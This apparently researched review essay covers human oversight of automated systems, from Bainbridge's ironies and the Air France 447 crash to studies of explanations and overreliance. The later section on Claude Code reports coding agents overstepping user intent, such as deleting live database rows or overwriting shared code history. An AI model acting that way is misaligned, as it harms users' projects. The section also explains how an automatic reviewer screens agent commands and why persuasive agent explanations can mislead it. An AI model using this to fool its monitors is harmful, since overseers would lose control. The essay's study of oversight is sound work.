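An operator who has only been watching may not be ready to act, even with every relevant number on display. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than a list of readings. An operator who has to act quickly after a long spell of automatic control must do so without this preparation. The 15 to 30 minute figure comes from observed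 working practice, not an experiment, so it shouldn't be taken as a constant. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) starts from the same concern, that a ship's officer whose awareness has faded can't be expected to resume control immediately.

Attention also fades. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. The pointer jumped double the usual distance twelve times every half-hour. The watchers missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Bainbridge concluded from research of this kind that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour where very little happens. Mackworth's results support a weaker claim, since people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But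 his watchers had nothing else to do and knew that signals would keep coming, whereas an operator may wait months for a real fault.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the automation's reliability went up and down, people caught 82% of the faults it missed. When its reliability stayed constant, as engineers normally intend, they caught 33%.

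Researchers call these effects the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator whom automation has removed from active control is slower to notice trouble and less able to deal with it. In an experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, people made route decisions for a car with an expert system (a program that applies stored rules) whose role ranged from no help to full automation. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make their next decision than those who had decided for themselves, though the delay was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Participants under full automation had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris blamed the shift from working things out to reading the system's answer, so showing a passive operator more data may not help much.

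It also matters which part of the work a person keeps. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, at ten levels of automation. They made the automation fail for a minute at a time, and in other trials froze the screen and asked students what was happening and what would happen next. Students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. Endsley and Kaber's fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), reports that this advantage held only while the automation worked. When it failed, students recovered worse if the computer had been carrying out actions for them. Oddly, awareness was higher when the computer did the choosing, perhaps because students then had more attention to spare for the screen. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated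 human-machine system performance* (2014) found that people flying a simulated mission responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision than when everything was automatic.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated rank correlations between the degree of automation and people's results, where +1 means every increase in automation went with a better result and −1 means every increase went with a worse one. On average, more automation tended to go with better routine performance (+0.51), but with worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34) and worse situation awareness (−0.29). They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

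The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. But the second figure seems to come from only two experiments, because the others didn't measure manual performance after a failure. It is suggestive, but there is too little evidence to support a rule about where automation should stop.

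Most of the participants were students, too. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) points out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and these four gave little support to the pattern. Air traffic controllers, for example, showed no effect on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning then tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator, varying how much of the work of running test procedures a computer did (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). The crews' awareness rose with automation, and they handled failures no worse.

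Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that a valve in the plant had failed, not the computer, and that a working computer might well make such a failure easier to manage. The awareness test asked crews which measurements were important, not what their current values were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect, and the crews reported feeling more out of the loop at higher automation. The objection about the valve seems decisive against reading the result as a refutation. Still, the experiment suggests that trained crews can keep their understanding of the plant when the automation works and something else breaks.

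In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley calls it a conundrum that the more reliable and capable a system becomes, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when needed. It is less clear how far this applies to cars on the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that studies disagree, with some finding that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

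### Accumulation, delay and the sugar factory

People also misjudge where a system is heading for reasons unrelated to boredom or automation. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation* (2009), Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Fewer than half could say when the most people were inside, and about a third could say when the fewest were.

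The number inside is a stock, which changes at a rate equal to the difference between two flows:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}.$$

The shop is fullest when arrivals fall to the rate of departures, which can be long after arrivals peak. Many people looking at a graph of the two rates chose the minute with the most arrivals or the largest gap between the lines. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic: people expect a stock, or accumulated quantity, to follow the shape of its flows. People still made the error with simpler graphs, other ways of presenting the data, familiar settings and extra motivation. This matters for control loops because operators manage many stocks, such as water in a tank, charge in a battery and jobs in a queue. An operator who sees a leak start to shrink may relax, although the tank keeps emptying as long as total outflow exceeds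 inflow.

Delayed feedback also makes control harder. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer had people command simulated fire-fighting units as a forest fire spread, and in some conditions the units' reports arrived late. Commanders with late reports lost more of the forest, and practice did little to help them allow for the delay. It is sensible to let the units make more decisions on the spot when the commander's information is old, but these commanders did so no more often than those who received prompt reports.

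Taken together, these results might suggest that nobody can control what they can't predict. The psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent showed in 1984 that this is wrong. Their participants managed an imaginary sugar factory by choosing the number of workers each turn, and tried to keep output at a target. A hidden rule set the output:

$$P_{t+1} = 2W_t - P_t + \text{a random } -1,\ 0 \text{ or } +1,$$

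where $P$ is output in thousands of tonnes and $W$ is the workforce in hundreds. The rule punishes the obvious strategy. With a target of 9 and a current output of 6, a manager who sets $W = 9$ and leaves it there gets 12, then 6, then 12 again, apart from the random part. The right choice depends on the last output: $W = (9 + P_t)/2$.

With practice, people got much better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Explaining the rule to them improved their answers but not their control. So operators can be better at controlling a system than their answers to a questionnaire suggest, and explaining the system well may not help them control it.

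This is counter-evidence, but it covers less than it seems to. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey re-examined the task in 1995 and found that people did best in situations where they had already made a correct choice, as though looking up an answer in memory. Such a memory is useful for routine work but of little help with a fault the operator has never met. People also build this kind of memory by making decisions and seeing the results, which an operator who only watches doesn't do.

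### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speeds. The aircraft was still flyable, but the two pilots, who had been monitoring a quiet night cruise while the captain rested, now had to fly it themselves.

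| Time (UTC) | Seconds since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, and one pilot takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 2:11:10 | About 65 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, and starts to fall |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft descending at about 10,000 feet a minute |
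| 2:11:45 | 100 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls kept raising it for most of the descent. Valid speed readings had returned within about a minute of the disconnection, and the crew could see the altitude falling and hear the warning. They had perceived much of what they needed, but according to the BEA, they never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

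The feedback was also misleading. Below a certain airspeed, the computers rejected the readings that the stall warning relied on, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. To someone working by trial and error, the right action seemed to set off the alarm. The cockpit had no display of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which would have shown that the plane was stalled.

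The accident shows that four minutes can be too little time when the operator's initial understanding of the situation is wrong. The pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One accident can't show how often crews lose track like this, and the crews of thirteen other flights examined by the BEA kept control after losing their speed readings in a similar way. The accident also doesn't show that the automation would have done better alone, because the autopilot had already disconnected.

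### Which remedies work?

Designers have tried better displays and alarms, more practice, and regular spells of manual control. Few experiments ask people to predict what the system will do, so most of the evidence that these measures improve people's predictions is indirect. It comes from how well people control the system or how soon they notice a fault.

Predictor displays are the most direct way to show an operator where a system is heading. A computer takes the current state, runs a model of the system forward much faster than real time, and draws the result beside the present reading. The operator can then act on the projection without being good at mental extrapolation. Engineers developed these displays in the 1950s and 1960s for vehicles such as submarines, which respond to the controls only after a long delay. In *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (2015),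 Shanqing Yin, Wickens and colleagues had 50 people run a simulated mixing plant with either no predictor or one of four kinds. The more detailed predictors generally helped people control the process, but one of intermediate detail was best overall, and the two coarsest were clearly inferior.

The weakness is that a predictor is only as good as its model. For the leaking tank, a model that assumes a sound tank would forecast a steady level right up to minute 60. A useful display has to estimate the leak first, from what goes in, what goes out and how fast the volume $V$ is changing:

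$$\text{leak} = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow} - \frac{dV}{dt}.$$

At minute 30 this gives $70 - 40 - 0 = 30$ litres a minute. If the display also tracks how fast the estimate is growing, it can forecast that the valve will reach its limit in another 30 minutes and the tank will be empty 20 minutes after that. But engineers can build such a display only for faults they have thought of, at least in general terms. The *Royal Majesty*'s display in effect made predictions from the wrong inputs.

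A trend alarm is simpler. Bainbridge recommended that the automation monitor the variables for unusual movement. In the tank example, an alarm set to sound when the valve is 10 percentage points further open than usual would go off at minute 10, which is 56 minutes before the level alarm. But if the tank leaks once a year and ordinary changes in demand trip the alarm once a week, 52 of every 53 alarms are false, and most operators would soon stop responding. Basing the alarm on the leak estimate instead of the valve position removes the false alarms caused by demand. A trend alarm improves detection more than projection, because the operator still has to work out what follows from the change.

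NASA training slides on automation recommend transparency, meaning displays that show what the automation is doing and why, to reduce the harm when it fails. The display that Cowen and Williams wanted for the boat is one example, and something like it would have helped the crew of the 747. Explaining the "why" may not help operators control the system, though, since in the sugar factory an explanation improved people's answers but not their control.

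Adaptive automation hands tasks back and forth between person and machine, on a schedule or in response to how the person is doing. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulator task in which automation monitored the engine. Everyone was poor at spotting automation failures at first. Partway through, some participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes, and they spotted significantly more failures after the automation was turned back on. The remedy seems easy, but nobody tested whether it also helped people predict what would happen next. Kaber and Endsley compared schedules of this sort in 2004 and found that intermediate levels of automation raised measured awareness without improving performance.

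Bainbridge had proposed something similar, a short period of hands-on control in every shift, mainly to preserve skill. She expected operators who no longer practised to lose their fine control first, so that they might make a process oscillate when they took over. But when Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, the pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. Their thinking had suffered more, and they had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the flight, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse. Practice at moving the controls would therefore not preserve much of what pilots lose.

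Simulators can exercise those thinking skills, but predictable sessions may mostly produce reassuring test results. In 2013 Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots the standard emergencies from their training, such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but more slowly and less consistently when they came unannounced. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a surprise test than pilots who had practised the same manoeuvres in a predictable order, though each group had only ten pilots. No simulator can present a fault that nobody knows about, as Bainbridge pointed out, so at most it can teach operators how to work out unfamiliar faults.

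Recent studies of AI suggest that skill loss extends beyond people who steer things. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was an observational comparison of different patients, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise a software agent. Participants who asked the assistant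 for explanations kept more of their understanding than those who handed it the work.

AI help can also raise people's confidence more than their understanding. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Untimed logic problems are very different from control-room work, but an operator who similarly overestimates how well they have judged a forecast may wait too long to check it.

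## Can a person check the machine's decision before it takes effect?

Even with enough time and a sound grasp of the situation, an operator still has to judge whether the machine's next action is right. Any arrangement in which a person approves the machine's decisions assumes that people can do this. Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper that they often can't.

### Bainbridge's argument

Companies install an automatic controller because it does the job better than an operator, she observed, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. In a complicated process, such as a chemical batch whose temperature must follow a set path over several hours, the operator needs special training or displays just to know what correct behaviour looks like. Her deeper objection has four steps:

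1. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more variables into account and apply more exact criteria.
2. So a person can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
3. All the person can do is judge, at a more general level, whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.
4. But if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement wasn't adequate for them, human judgement can't settle which of them to accept.

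In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". If a controller adjusts 40 valves once a second, an operator who needs three seconds to check one setting takes two minutes to check them all, and by then the controller has replaced the settings 120 times.

Bainbridge had in mind a computer with written rules. Nobody wrote the rules that a learned controller follows, so the operator has no specification to check its decisions against, however much time is available. The operator can only judge whether the decisions are acceptable, and Bainbridge's argument then depends on the claim that human judgement isn't good enough to do this.

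Companies automate some jobs to save wages or to spare people tedious work, so the machine isn't always better at the job than a person. Even when it is better overall, people may be better at part of the job. A driver who can't issue 100 steering commands a second, for example, can still tell that the car is heading for a ditch. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI model and paid raters judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the raters' majority verdict. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The model's confidence scores identified which sentences to leave to people, so this approach depends on those scores being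 reliable.

### When checking is easier than deciding

Bainbridge also assumed that checking a decision in real time means keeping up with the computer that makes it. But for some problems, a person can check the answer without repeating the work.

Suppose a grid company has to repair 20 power lines, each in one of three weeks, and 30 pairs of lines must not be out of service in the same week. There are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign the weeks, and finding one that works may take a long search. An operator can check a proposed plan in a minute by spending two seconds on each of the 30 pairs to confirm that its two lines are assigned different weeks.

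This is a version of the mathematical problem of graph colouring. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses graph colouring, and a maze in which the computer highlights a path to the exit, to explain when AI advice is easy to check. The check shows that the repair plan breaks no rule, but not that it is the cheapest. If the computer reports that no plan exists, the operator has no short proof to check.

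Other decisions can't be checked so quickly. Suppose a program recommends paying a gas plant to stand by this evening because it puts the chance of a sudden drop in wind at 20%. The operator has no time to redo the forecast, and so can only trust the program or follow a hunch. The evening's outcome won't show whether the forecast was right, since a forecast of 20% may have been correct even if the wind holds. Telling a true 20% from a true 10% would take the results of about 70 such evenings, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. An engineer in the outer loop can do that by auditing a season's forecasts.

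Fok and Weld looked at 29 tasks from published studies in which an AI system gave people advice and an explanation. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, the person and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. Fok and Weld presumably knew the results when they classified the tasks, which may have made the difference between the two groups look larger than it is.

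The easier a check is to spell out, the less reason there is to give it to an operator. A program can compare 30 pairs of dates in far less than a second, and its accuracy doesn't fall with repetition.

### Judging the outcome instead of the reasoning

People can sometimes recognise a bad decision without knowing how the machine reached it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an operator who checks the video after security software flags someone as a threat, and sees that the person has no weapon. Bainbridge advised that computers that catch operators' mistakes should in most cases check the effects of an action, because this makes no assumptions about the operator's strategy. The advice works equally well when a person checks the machine.

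The imagined operator's task is much easier than approving military targets under pressure, because the error is visible on the screen before anyone acts on it. But the operator sees only the people the software flags, and so can't correct it when it misses an armed person. Some harms also appear too late for this kind of check. In Spain, the grid operators' measures reduced the oscillations as intended but also raised the voltage, which became dangerous only minutes later.

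Wood and Rebera argue that practical judgement is hard to write down as rules. The laws of war may permit an attack on an enemy soldier who is bathing, yet a person watching may see a reason to hold fire that no targeting rule covers. Wood and Rebera say that if people could turn this sensitivity into rules, engineers could program it and probably would have done so already.

This argument is good against hand-written rules but weaker against learned systems, which pick up a great deal from examples that nobody has managed to write down. Still, training a system to identify targets doesn't teach it when to spare a legitimate one, and an operator may notice considerations that its designers never thought to include. Wood and Rebera offer no experiment to show how often people do this well. They also describe judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can use up, and advise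 commanders to save it for the decisions that need it most. By their account, someone who has to approve hundreds of routine actions may have little judgement left for an important one.

### Slowing the machine down

Bainbridge wrote that if operators must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate they can follow, even if this isn't the most efficient way. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace the steps back to find where the disagreement began.

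The harm from pausing for human review depends on how much delay the task can tolerate. In the driving simulations by Wang and colleagues, half a second of added delay made most runs fail, and a person needs far longer than that to review a decision. Pausing a software agent is seldom dangerous, but it can be slow. If the agent takes 200 actions and waits 15 seconds for approval of each, the job takes 50 minutes longer. Simplifying the machine so that a person can check it more easily can make it less capable. Engineers could replace a learned driving model with a short list of rules that anyone can follow, but such a list can't interpret a busy street, which is why they turned to learning.

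Checking also takes effort, even when the person can follow every step. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many designers would rather keep the complex machine and have it explain its decisions. An explanation could help people accept more of the right decisions or reject more of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these effects, because when a machine is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy. Researchers therefore also measure how often people follow the machine when it is wrong, which is called overreliance.

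In early studies, explanations of an AI's answers improved people's accuracy, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people and would have done better alone. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether book and beer reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. With 1,626 participants, person and AI together were more accurate than either alone. However, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

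Language models now write much more fluent explanations, but the results look similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI model that was right about three cars in four. Written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, but no better at overriding wrong advice. On average, participants would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI.

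Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When these two agreed, participants caught 25.0% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only the overall verdict. People treated the agreement as confirmation, even though Mishra and colleagues had picked the cars so that it was no sign that the advice was right.

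The form of the explanation matters. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people science and maths problems that were mostly too hard for them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Jain and colleagues varied what raters saw when judging the sentences the model was unsure about. One version showed search results and quoted evidence but no verdict.

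In the table, the value before each arrow is for people without the explanation, and the value after it is for people with it. The last column for Palod and colleagues is derived from their published accuracy figures.

| Study | What people saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Written explanation | 62% → 65% | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
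| Palod and colleagues | Raw reasoning | 54% → 60% | 61% → 76% | 47% → 45% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 54% → 58% | 61% → 75% | 47% → 42% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 54% → 60% | 61% → 68% | 47% → 53% |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence without a verdict | Rose to 73% | 71% → 79% | 62% → 64% |

Showing people evidence without a verdict, or arguments on both sides, raised their accuracy without making them worse at catching errors. Both leave the conclusion to the reader, which fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when people can use it to test the answer. The support is thin, since Palod and colleagues had only 25 people in each group and a six-point gap on wrong answers could be chance. They conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. That description fits their figures for the one-sided argument better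 than those for the raw reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about two.

When Jain and colleagues showed raters the model's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, accuracy reached 86% where the model was right, but raters did significantly worse than unaided ones where it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working unaided.

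People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. The 50 participants in Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or as a set of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors the researchers had planted when the reasoning was a plain series of steps. With the preferred formats, they raised more false alarms about correct reasoning and showed high trust but little willingness to check. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

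Results from doctors are a little better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with an AI system's diagnosis and 82.7% when it also gave explanations, though 20 of them did worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with a map of the image areas that had influenced it, but the second gain was too small to be significant. Both studies' figures are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the doctors caught more of the AI's errors.

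A common reason for these failures is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss or discount evidence against it. Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest how it may work. Participants could decline to answer a question, but with access to AI advice they almost never did, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would have reached on their own. Paying them for accuracy reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One interpretation in the study is that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough. An operator affected in this way would approve a questionable action without feeling unsure about it.

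Hiding the machine's answer from the person checking it may help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. This difference didn't appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

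Hardly any of this research concerns fast loops. Mishra and colleagues made people look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and a 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds to read. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, overreliance and similar biases appeared in three of 11 studies of well-calibrated trust, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short, as it nearly always is for operators of fast systems.

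### Approving a software agent's commands

Coding agents let researchers watch people approve a machine's actions one at a time. Claude Code, an agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

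A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of what agents do is probably safe to approve. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, reports from another Anthropic study that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user who refuses nine of them, plus 21 harmless commands they didn't want, approves 97% of the prompts. A careless user who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but on average catches fewer than one of the ten dangerous ones.

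Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They are well placed to judge a plan because it describes the whole job in ordinary language and they know best what they want done. Some rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but were also more likely to let it run without approving each step. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose steadily with experience. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each action beforehand ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop").

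The change may not mean better supervision. Step-by-step approval was the default setting, so part of the trend may just be people adjusting the product to their taste. The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is a fair reading of four extra interruptions per 100 turns. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

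To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Only six of the commands that testers stopped got past the automatic reviewer, so using both would have caught 943.

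This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. Still, the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people guarding their own files. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every danger. In earlier tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, Anthropic found that the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%.

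Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did as well as in how they reviewed it. If the safety systems flagged trivial problems more often in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

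The company has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and it says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Gomes and McPeak also argue, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, but they write for Cursor, which sells a competing product.

Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier article. The automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic called switching to it "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In each of the 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample can't show how many such actions people overlook. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible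 if people pay more attention when prompts are rare and the stakes are real, but the experiment with paid testers didn't examine this.

The automatic reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanation of what it is doing, because a plausible excuse could persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. Persuasive explanations caused the same problem in the experiments on people. When Anthropic added the agent's explanation and the output of the commands, the reviewer did worse.

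In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the agent might take this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The user knows what they meant, so they can settle that question in a few seconds.

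## When does human judgement improve on the machine's decision?

An operator improves on a machine only if they correct more of its decisions than they spoil. How selective they must be in overriding it depends on how good the machine is.

### The break-even rule

Take a decision with two options, such as stop or go, so that reversing a wrong decision always produces the right one. The machine is right with probability $a$. The operator overrides a share $h$ of its wrong decisions and a share $f$ of its right ones. The final decision is then right with probability

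$$a(1-f) + (1-a)h.$$

This is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)h > af$, which gives

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right. The left-hand side is the operator's probability of overriding a wrong decision divided by the probability of overriding a right one. For an operator with $h = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$, that ratio is 12. The table shows what this operator does to 1,000 decisions by each of two machines.

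| | Machine right 95% of the time | Machine right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 30 of 50 | 120 of 200 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 47.5 of 950 | 40 of 800 |
| Final accuracy | 93.25% | 88% |
| Ratio $h/f$ needed to break even | 19 | 4 |

The operator corrects as many decisions as they spoil when the machine is right 12 times out of 13, or about 92.3% of the time. With a more accurate machine, the same operator spoils more decisions than they correct. If the machine is right 99.9% of the time, an operator who still caught 60% of its errors would have to override fewer than about 6 in 10,000 of its right decisions to improve on it.

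If there are more than two options, $h$ should count only overrides that end in a right decision. For example, it should not count an override in which a driver rejects the car's path but steers into a different obstacle.

This rule restates Campagner and colleagues' test for a useful operator. They also published counts from seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The values of $h$ and $f$ below follow from those counts.

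| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | $h$ | $f$ | $h/f$ (needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 (4.1) |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 (2.3) |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 (5.0) |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 (4.2) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 (4.0) |
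| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 (3.5) |
| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 (2.7) |

Doctors corrected a larger share of the AI's errors on knee scans than on colorectal growths, yet they made the results worse on the knee scans and better on the growths. This is because they also rejected 20% of the AI's right answers on the knee scans, compared with 5% on the growths. Counting only the errors that an operator catches would therefore wrongly rank the knee-scan doctors higher.

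In the four studies where doctors lowered the AI's accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That explanation doesn't fit the knee-scan study well, because the doctors corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors and lowered accuracy by overriding it too often. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI advice, and the two that used a real system (for spinal fractures and colorectal growths) both showed a gain.

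### When some errors cost more than others

The rule so far treats all errors as equally bad. Let $C_m$ be the average cost of the machine's errors that the operator corrects, and $C_o$ the average cost of the errors that the operator introduces. The operator then reduces the total cost if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{C_o}{C_m}.$$

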